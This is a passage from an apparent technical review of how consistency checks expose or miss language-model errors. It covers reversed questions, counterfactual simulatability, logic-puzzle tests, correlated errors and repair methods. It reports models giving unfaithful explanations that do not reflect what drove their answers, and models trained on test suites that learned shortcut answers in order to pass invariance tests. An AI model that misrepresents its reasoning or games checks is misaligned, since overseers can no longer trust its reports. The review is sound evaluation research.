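One pair of questions compared two novels. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered yes to both:

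| Question | Typical reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is *The Great Hunt* longer than *House of Leaves*? | About 800 pages against about 700 | Yes |
| Is *House of Leaves* longer than *The Great Hunt*? | About 700 pages against about 600 | Yes |

Two books can't each be longer than the other, so at least one answer is wrong. The reasoning is also inconsistent, because the same edition of *The Great Hunt* can't have both 800 and 600 pages. Anyone who read only one response would have seen a valid comparison of two plausible numbers.

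The pair doesn't establish why this happened. The model may be biased towards yes and supply whatever page count supports that answer, in which case the explanation is unfaithful. It may instead lack reliable information about the book's length and produce a different estimate each time, so each answer could follow from the number written above it. Or the question may be ambiguous, since page counts depend on the edition.

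A tester can check whether a model knows a fact by asking for that fact alone. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning for the release date of a Tamil film, *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013. When they asked whether the film came out later than *Taal*, a film from 1999, it answered yes 23 times out of 25, and when they reversed the question, it answered yes 25 times out of 25. Unbiased guesses would almost never be this lopsided, so although the model didn't know the date, something about the question determined which way it guessed.

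A model that answers yes when asked whether film A came out later than film B, and yes again when the films are swapped, might tend to answer yes regardless of the question, or it might tend to assume that the first film named is the later one. To separate these explanations, a tester can ask whether one film came out *earlier* than the other, again in both orders. A model that tends to answer yes will do so twice, while one that assumes the first film is later will answer no twice.

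Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't settled the cause. Changing the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, and the answer might then follow faithfully from those facts. But they found pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Gemini compared latitudes to conclude that the Ajay River was not south of the salt flat, but when the question was reversed, its reasoning was often that "south of" means little between continents. For the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs had this kind of switch. They also used Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity before it began reasoning to predict how often it would answer yes to each type of question, and the predictions explained about two thirds of the variation. This suggests that part of the bias is there before the reasoning starts, though the method isn't a black-box check.

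Ambiguous questions cast more doubt on the low rates of unfaithfulness than on the high ones. Repeatedly filtering out unclear questions cut the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. One of the researchers then checked 300 pairs that had survived the filter and judged 2% of them still ambiguous. Nine of the 16 rates in the main test are below 2%, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all the unfaithful pairs behind those nine rates.

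Ambiguous questions may explain some of the published contradictions. DeepSeek R1 contradicted itself about whether Carson City is north of Cape May County. The county's northern tip is further north than the city, but most of the county isn't. Claude, with the larger reasoning budget, contradicted itself about the area of Mérida, which is 27 km² on Spanish Wikipedia and 59 km² on English Wikipedia. ChatGPT-4o's contradiction rate fell almost to zero once it could answer "N/A". But GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49% is much too high for ambiguity to explain, and it hardly fell when "N/A" was available.

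### Predicting answers from an explanation

Reversed questions work only for comparisons. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general test, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether someone who reads a model's explanation can predict its answers to altered questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

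In the full procedure, a language model writes up to ten related questions for each explanation, and people decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies. The score is

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A second measure, generality, records how varied those questions are, since a narrow explanation supports only a narrow range of predictions.

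A model can fail this test by giving a correct answer. Suppose it says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. It would then have to say that penguins can fly to pass, and would fail if it correctly said that they can't. The test can also wrongly flag a model as inconsistent, because readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers will expect it to say that pigs can. But a model that wrongly believes pigs aren't omnivores could say that they can't and still be following its own rule.

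GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written after it. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so more persuasive explanations were no better for predicting the model's other answers.

Precision alone doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed. If a model is usually right, a reader who knows the subject can predict most of its answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore have people or models make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation added ten percentage points and corrected a third of the errors.

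*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The gains were similar when the predictor read the written reasoning instead of an explanation meant for the user. The explanations therefore carried information about how the models decide, but those from the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

A tester can also look for the cause of an answer by editing the question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that adds a random number to a minimum, giving the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change the calculation, the error appeared in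 only one of 30. An explanation of the original answer that discussed only the arithmetic would have left out the names that caused the mistake.

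## Which wrong answers the checks catch and which they miss

A consistency check can expose a wrong answer only if that answer conflicts with another of the model's outputs. Several studies have used answer keys to measure how often this happens, and found that many wrong answers, often most, cause no conflict.

### From violations to errors

Suppose a tester asks 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, and the two answers in each pair should match. In 20 pairs they don't. One answer in each of those pairs must be right and the other wrong, because yes and no are the only options. In five more pairs, the model gives the same wrong answer twice. It has therefore given 20 + 10 = 30 wrong answers out of 200, or 15%. In general,

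average error rate = violation rate / 2 + rate of consistent errors

Here, that is 20% / 2 + 5% = 15%. The formula also works for negation, where the two answers should differ. A consistent error is then a pair such as "no" to "Are cats mammals?" and "yes" to "Are cats not mammals?"

Without an answer key, the tester knows only the violation rate. The average error rate is at least half the violation rate, but there is no useful upper bound, because the 80 pairs without a violation could all be right or all be wrong. The average error rate could be from 10% to 90%. With no violations, it could be from 0% to 100%.

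Some relations allow both answers in a violation to be wrong. A model that says Rex is a dog but not a mammal gives two wrong answers if Rex is a cat. Both answers can also be wrong when the model is allowed to answer "Cannot be determined". In these cases, half the violation rate is still a lower bound on the average error rate, provided the violations are genuine. Cho and colleagues found that 38% of the violations they inspected were false alarms. If the same proportion applied here, a violation rate of 20% would guarantee an average error rate of only 6.2%, rather than 10%.

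Comparing a model's overall accuracy on two sets of wordings can miss inconsistent answers, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Comparing the two answers to each question avoids this problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed little between wordings, but in the worst cases a model was right on one wording and wrong on the other for more than 23% of questions.

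### What one follow-up question catches

LGMT finds violations without an answer key, but its logic puzzles came with one, and Zhou and colleagues used it afterwards to work out how many errors the test had missed. These are the results for GPT-5.2 when it wrote out its reasoning without seeing worked examples, as percentages of all pairs:

| | Same verdict on the follow-up | Different verdict (violation) | Total |
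|---|---|---|---|
| Source verdict right | 56.84 | 16.50 | 73.34 |
| Source verdict wrong | 16.40 | 10.26 | 26.66 |
| Total | 73.24 | 26.76 | 100 |

The model got 26.66% of the source puzzles wrong. The check caught 38% of these errors (10.26 percentage points) and missed the rest because the model repeated its wrong verdict on the follow-up. The errors caught may include some pairs in which both verdicts were wrong but different, since the model could answer true, false or unknown.

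A violation is also weak evidence that the source verdict in particular is wrong. The check flagged 26.76% of source verdicts, and 38% of those were wrong (10.26% of all source verdicts). This matches the earlier 38% only because GPT-5.2 had about as many violations as source errors. Among the verdicts that the check didn't flag, 22% were wrong. Discarding every flagged verdict would remove more than a quarter of the answers and raise accuracy only from 73% to 78%.

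The lower bound, half the violation rate, is loose here too. It is 13.4%, while the true average error rate over both puzzles was at least 29.8%.

The other five models give a similar picture:

| Model | Both right | Violation | Same wrong verdict twice | Source verdicts wrong | Share of source errors flagged | Share of flagged source verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 38% | 38% |
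| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% | 26.5% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% | 34.6% | 36% | 49% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% | 30.1% | 35% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 30.6% | 29% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% | 27.6% | 50% | 47% |

Claude and DeepSeek Reasoner got almost the same share of source puzzles wrong, and Claude was right on both puzzles in a pair only about four points more often. But DeepSeek Reasoner's errors were less likely to repeat, so the check found more of them, which makes Claude look much more reliable when the models are judged by violations alone.

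The violation rate can even rise when a model improves. When DeepSeek Reasoner was prompted to write out its reasoning, its accuracy on source puzzles rose from 61.8% to 72.4%, but its violation rate also rose, from 20.7% to 29.4%, because consistent errors fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. Adding worked examples to GPT-5.2's prompt lowered its violation rate by eight points but its source errors by only two, and its consistent errors rose from 16.4% to 18.2%. A tester without an answer key would have thought that DeepSeek Reasoner had got worse and that GPT-5.2 had improved more than it had.

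### Errors in the answer key

The answer key affects which answers count as right or wrong, but not the violation rate. LGMT drew 995 puzzles from FOLIO, 4,245 from LogicNLI and 1,000 from ProverQA.

FOLIO has known errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked its validation set by hand and corrected 17 labels. They give this as 8.4% of the set, although 17 of the 275 entries they reviewed would be 6.2%. *LINC* (2023) had earlier found eight labels out of 204 that contradicted the dataset's own formulas. Most of LGMT's FOLIO puzzles must come from the much larger training set, where *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also reports mislabelled problems.

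A model that solves a mislabeled puzzle correctly both times will appear to have made a consistent error, because both answers disagree with the answer key. Suppose that 8.4% of all LGMT's labels were wrong and that GPT-5.2 did as well on those puzzles as on the others. Its true rate of consistent errors would then be about 12% instead of 16.4%, its source error rate would be about 21% instead of 26.7%, and the check would have flagged about 44% of the source errors instead of 38%. But FOLIO supplied only 16% of the puzzles, so the correction is probably smaller unless the other collections have as many wrong labels.

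ProverQA probably has fewer wrong labels, because its creators verified the labels with a theorem prover, according to *Certify What You Plant* (2026). Some of its wording can still be misread. *Prove What You Can* (2026) notes that ProverQA uses "either … or" to mean "one but not both". A model that reads the phrase as allowing both could give an answer that differs from the key and repeat it on the follow-up, which would count as a consistent error.

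Wrong formulas are a more serious problem for LGMT than wrong labels because LGMT builds its follow-ups from formulas. Brunello and colleagues found at least one incorrect formula in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries. Zhou and colleagues removed entries whose formulas their software couldn't read, but about 32% of the entries had readable formulas with the wrong meaning. A follow-up based on such a formula may be a different puzzle with a different answer. If a model solves both puzzles correctly, LGMT records a violation, and the follow-up verdict is wrong according to the key. These false alarms inflate the 16.50% of pairs in which GPT-5.2 seemed to get only the source puzzle right. If they made up three of those percentage points, a flagged source verdict would be wrong 43% of the time instead of 38%.

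### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as consistent only if the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning. They treated two answers as having the same meaning if an automated test showed that each implied the other.

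In tests on trivia and science questions with nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these errors made up a larger share of the total. A check that compares repeated answers would therefore miss a larger share of a better model's mistakes.

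The total could have stayed steady even if larger models corrected some misconceptions, because they may also have settled on a single wrong answer to questions where smaller models gave varying answers. Tan and colleagues didn't separate these two effects. They tested models from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

They then tested whether existing methods could tell the wrong answers from right ones. The standard score is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that measures how much the meaning of the samples varies scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors. It could do worse than guessing because some right answers varied a little, while the consistent errors, by definition, never did.

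Other studies have found the same weakness. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), agreement between samples scored only 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B on answers given with at least 95% confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 samples on graduate science questions and competition mathematics. In one set of results on the science questions, self-agreement was about 80% or higher on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong.

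A model that gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question may still change its answer when the tester rewords the question. How often this happens depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared errors across prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular myths, persisted whatever the prompt. Errors on the medical test Med-HALT varied much more, which suggests that the models were often guessing. Rewording should therefore expose many of the medical errors but few of the myths.

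### Asking a second model

A mistake that one model makes consistently may not be repeated by another. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

They used this difference to improve a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. They had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another classifier on the second model's activity. Combining the two classifiers raised scores on consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. Larger second models helped more. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' internal activity, so it is not a black-box check.

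Other studies found much more overlap between models' errors. On a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

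The 9.6% is low partly because Tan and colleagues counted only cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer every time. Its answers were also free-form. Wrong answers would probably repeat more often on a multiple-choice test, which offers only a few, one of them often more plausible than the rest.

Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the study gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

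Using a less similar model may help less than it seems. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, and independent errors would lower it to 4%.

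Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this with 15 open-weight models. With classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different family.

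They also found a way to count some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, even if the tester doesn't know which claim is false. After correcting for the models' bias towards yes, these cases accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its two answers were as consistent with each other as the correct answers would be.

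### Why the method finds more faults in ordinary programs

Metamorphic testing has a much better record on ordinary software. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave students three hours of training in the method. The students then found 99 valid relations for five Java programs, which did tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks.

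The researchers then used software to create 4,733 altered versions of the programs, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator. They compared three ways of finding the faults: waiting for a crash, checking the relations, and comparing each output with that of the original program, which served as an oracle. Their score was

(faults found with relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with oracle − faults found by crashes)

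A score of 0 means that the relations were no better than watching for crashes, and a score of 1 means that they were as good as the oracle. Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the follow-ups included inputs that the oracle test didn't use. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to reach 0.9.

Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. Sets of relations that tested different properties generally found more faults than random sets of the same size. The students' relations also revealed three real bugs in the published code. In one of them, a line of the matrix program set the wrong entry of a list to 1, and 17 of the 22 relations for that program exposed the bug.

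These scores are not comparable with LGMT's 38%. Liu and colleagues counted a fault as found if any of about 1,000 test inputs revealed it, while the 38% is the share of individual wrong verdicts that a single follow-up flagged. Suppose one weakness causes ten wrong answers, and each has an independent 38% chance of being flagged. The check then has a 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or about 99%, chance of flagging at least one. A consistency check may therefore often reveal a weakness in a model and still miss most of the wrong answers that the weakness causes.

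The faults are also different. Randomly changing a plus sign to a minus sign will usually break some relation between a program's outputs, but a programmer who misunderstands the task may write a program that does the wrong thing consistently, like the one that returns the square of the sine. The study didn't include such misunderstandings, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in a program's specification make the method less effective. A popular myth that a language model has learned is more like a misunderstanding than a random change to the code.

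### What no consistency check can see

Some errors escape every possible consistency check. Statements are logically independent if knowing whether some of them are true never settles whether the others are. A model can judge each of n such statements true or false, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. All of these sets are consistent, but only one is entirely correct. For 20 statements, 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 consistent sets contain an error.

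Asking about combinations of facts can fail to expose wrong answers about the individual facts. Suppose a model answers that Ann owns a dog and Ben doesn't, when the reverse is true. If its other answers follow from these two, it will correctly answer that at least one of them owns a dog and that they don't both own one. It will also pass every check based on negation, contraposition or De Morgan's laws, because its answers could all be true together.

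A tester is more likely to catch a wrong answer when facts constrain each other. For "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a mammal", only three of the four combinations of true and false are consistent, because Rex can't be a dog without being a mammal. If a model dates a letter to 1850 and says its author was born in 1870, the tester can spot the contradiction without knowing either correct date. The more such links a tester checks, the harder it is for a false belief to fit with the true ones. But a model that gets both dates wrong may still pass if the wrong dates are compatible.

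Knowing some of the answers helps a tester more than running more consistency checks. If the facts are independent, each known answer rules out half of the remaining sets of beliefs, while no number of consistency checks can rule out any of them.

Checks on probabilities have the same limitation. The forecaster that assigns 50% to every event passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though it uses no information about the events. It does fail the conditional check.

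Fixing that doesn't require any knowledge either. Three unrelated events have eight possible combinations of outcomes. A forecaster can treat all eight as equally likely and add up the probabilities of those that fit each question. This gives 50% for any one event, 25% for any two together and 75% for at least one of two. These estimates obey the rules of probability because they all come from the same set of possibilities. On questions about single events, the forecaster's Brier score will still be 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% to everything.

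### Arbitrary answers can be consistent

Some researchers hoped that consistency could pick out the truth inside a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed training a classifier on a model's internal activity without labels. The method attaches "Yes" and then "No" to each question, and the classifier gives a probability to each version. If p and q are these two probabilities, training reduces

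penalty = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term enforces the negation rule. The second keeps the classifier from always outputting 50%, which would make the first term zero but the second 0.25. The paper argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy such a rule.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring the penalty to zero. For example, p could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, with q = 1 − p. Then p + q − 1 = 0 and the smaller of p and q is 0, so the penalty is zero. There are 2ᴺ such assignments for N questions, and all of them have zero penalty, so the penalty can't distinguish the true one from the others.

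The theorem shows that such classifiers exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained classifiers on the activity of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the classifiers learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

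In a more realistic test, each prompt stated what someone called Alice thought of the review. The classifiers tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the classifiers may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

More consistency rules might eliminate features such as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would be enough. Language models learn from text by people with many different beliefs, and a model may be able to represent what a member of a political group or a believer in a superstition would say. Such a person's beliefs can be largely consistent, so a model that answers every question as that person would can also pass a black-box check without giving its best estimate of the truth.

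### Matching checks to errors

A consistency check catches an error only if the tester asks a follow-up question on which that error would produce a conflicting answer. Such a question is hardest to find when the model has left something out. Suppose a model gives a bridge a 70% chance of opening on time. The tester asks about a possible strike, and the model puts the chance of a strike at 30%, the chance of an on-time opening with a strike at 10%, and the chance without one at 80%. By the law of total probability, the chance of opening on time should be 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 59%. The gap suggests the model hadn't properly considered a strike, but the tester had to think of strikes to find it.

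An omission may also leave the answer unchanged. *Certify What You Plant* found that in 54% of ProverQA's hard problems, the conclusion follows from fewer premises than the published reasoning uses. A model could overlook one of the extra premises and still answer correctly every time. Invalid steps can also lead to right answers. *Beyond Correctness* found that models with similar accuracy differed in how logically coherent their written steps were.

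The table lists the checks that can reveal each type of error and how the error can still escape.

| Error | Example | Checks that can reveal it | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model subtracts any number that comes with the word "smaller" | A follow-up that removes the word | Every follow-up keeps the word |
| Slip | The model adds two numbers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next | Repeating the question, or any follow-up with the same answer | The model happens to make the same slip each time |
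| Misread negation | Asked what is not the capital of Spain, the model answers "Madrid" | Asking the question with and without "not" | The tester compares only negated questions with each other |
| False premise | The model wrongly believes that one book is longer than another and reasons correctly from that | Questions that link the belief to other facts, such as page counts | The model's answers about the other facts fit the false belief |
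| Shared misconception | The model repeats a popular myth | Questions about facts that contradict the myth, or a second model | The second model has learned the same myth |
| Omitted consideration | A forecast ignores a possible strike | Conditional questions that mention the strike | The tester doesn't think of it either |
| Invalid step with a right answer | The model tries one set of values and rules out all the others | Asking about the step alone, or changing the problem so that the step leads to a wrong answer | The tester compares only final answers to the same problem |

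## What happens when models are made to pass the checks

Developers can also use consistency checks to change a model's answers, either by adjusting them afterwards or by training the model to give consistent ones. This removes violations of the checks, but the answers may still be wrong.

The 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions in the earlier example had 20 violations and five consistent errors, for an average error rate of 15%. Suppose a developer makes the two answers in every pair match. If both answers end up right in 14 of the 20 conflicting pairs, the other six become consistent errors and the error rate falls to 11%. If both end up right in only six, the other 14 become consistent errors and the error rate rises to 19%. The violation rate is zero either way, so a tester without an answer key can't tell whether the model got better or worse.

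### Choosing the most probable consistent answers

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which corrects a model's answers without retraining it. The model proposes answers and assigns each a probability, and a second model estimates which answers contradict or imply each other. A solver then searches for the set of answers with the highest product of scores. Accepting an answer with probability p multiplies the product by p / (1 − p), and breaking a relation that the second model detected with confidence c multiplies it by 1 − c. The researchers used labelled questions to decide how much weight to give each model.

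In one example, a model gives Tbilisi as its top answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The solver keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and switches Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

In another, a model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow doesn't have feet. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 90%, 95% and 60%, and treat the logical rule as certain. The solver then has to reverse at least one answer:

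| Answer reversed | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.057 |
| Birds have feet | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.027 |
| A sparrow doesn't have feet | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.342 |

It reverses the third answer, and all three are now right.

Now suppose a model answers, with the same three confidences, that a whale is a fish, that every fish has gills, and that a whale doesn't have gills. The products are the same, so the solver again reverses the third answer, even though this time it was right and the first was wrong. The model's answers are now consistent, but two of them are wrong instead of one.

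ConCoRD helped on average. On BeliefBank's questions, it raised one model's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and the share of logical rules that the answers satisfied from 83.5% to 92.0%. F1 is an accuracy score suited to data in which most correct answers are "no". Using BeliefBank's handwritten rules instead of the second model's estimates raised the share of satisfied rules further, to 93.4%, but raised F1 only to 0.862, possibly because ConCoRD ignores relations it is unsure of.

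### Repairing forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built a similar tool for probabilities, called ArbitrageForecaster. It has four steps:

1. Write related questions that form a consistency check with the original question.
2. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
3. Find the coherent prices that would guarantee a trader the largest profit against those answers.
4. Return the trader's price for the original question as the new forecast.

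The tool applies several checks by repeating these steps with the updated forecast, giving it more weight each time because it already combines several answers.

The new forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For paraphrases, the trader's price is the average of the two forecasts in log-odds, so the tool changes the first forecast to about 0.55. But it adjusts the second forecast by averaging it with the third, which gives about 0.65, so the first two still differ by about ten percentage points.

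Applying the tool to its own output can narrow the gap, but the cost grows quickly. Running all ten checks takes 49 language model calls per question. Four levels of repetition would take 49⁴ calls, or about 5.8 million, and would cost an estimated $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three of the checks, using GPT-4o mini. These are the results on news questions after four rounds of repair:

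| Checks used for repair | Average violation on those checks | Average violation on all ten checks | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

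Each repair worked on the checks it used, but the researchers found no reliable gain on other checks or in accuracy. Repairing forecasts with the negation check more than doubled the average violation on the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate.

A badly answered negation could cause this. Suppose the model gives event A 20% and "A and B" 10%, which is coherent, but answers only 60% to the awkward question "Will it not be the case that both A and B happen?" That answer implies 40% for "A and B", and averaging it with the original 10% in log-odds gives 21%, above A's 20%.

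The expected-evidence repair did better, reducing the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improving the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected this, because the check brings a related event into the forecast instead of another wording of the same question. The evidence comes from one small model, and they don't consider it clear.

### Training on a test suite

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained BERT models on CheckList's own test suites. They always tested on new cases, but sometimes they also left a whole skill, a group of related skills or a type of test out of training. Their score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the suite and accuracy on the ordinary benchmark, so it is low if either is low:

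| Task and extra training | Before | Skills in training | New skill | New group of skills | New type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, suite only | 72.9 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment, suite and ordinary data | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions, suite only | 74.7 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Duplicate questions, suite and ordinary data | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
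| Reading, suite only | 67.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Reading, suite and ordinary data | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Most of the gain on duplicate questions disappeared when the test covered a new group of skills. In reading comprehension, training on the suite alone cut exact matches on the ordinary benchmark from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of the reading models had learned to give a useless answer, such as the first word of the passage or a full stop, whenever a question resembled an invariance test. They passed those tests because the answer never changed, and they still answered the suite's labelled questions almost perfectly.

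A sentiment model trained without any of the suite's labelled questions learned a similar shortcut. It classified 95% of film reviews as negative, although only 47% were, but classified almost none of the suite's labelled sentences as negative.

Training on one skill could also damage another. Swapping the names doesn't change the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?", but it does change the meaning of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" Models trained on only one of these kinds of question tended to treat the other kind the same way. Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented the worst failures, but Luz de Araujo and Roth still advise against training on the tests.

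### Labels chosen to fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to produce training data without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false by searching for a high value of

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

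where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model could guess each label from the rest.

Logical consistency alone allows too many labellings. Take the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests", each paired with its reverse. Labelling the first claim true and the second false creates no contradiction. But those two labels don't suggest a single idea of harmlessness, so the model can't easily predict one from the other.

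The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Llama models trained on ICM's labels judged mathematics solutions correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Models picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies 68.0% of the time when trained on ICM's labels and 65.5% when trained on labels from human annotators. The older method based on negation, which Farquhar and colleagues criticised, scored 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks.

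Wen and colleagues credit most of this success to mutual predictability. Removing the logical rules made little difference on TruthfulQA, but without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label on the task of comparing replies.

ICM did no better than chance on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned about what makes a poem good favored such poems.

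A more worrying failure is for the labels to be consistent with each other but track the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

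### Training a model to agree with itself

Current training methods mostly score each answer separately. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should also train for relations between answers, for example by adding a penalty for inconsistency.

Training models to pass consistency checks has had mixed results. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trained models to respond consistently across 26 languages and achieved a significant improvement. But in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a penalty for inconsistent answers to reworded requests did not help a small classifier. Its accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and its consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise. The classifier's normal training already grouped requests of the same type, which may have left little for the penalty to improve.

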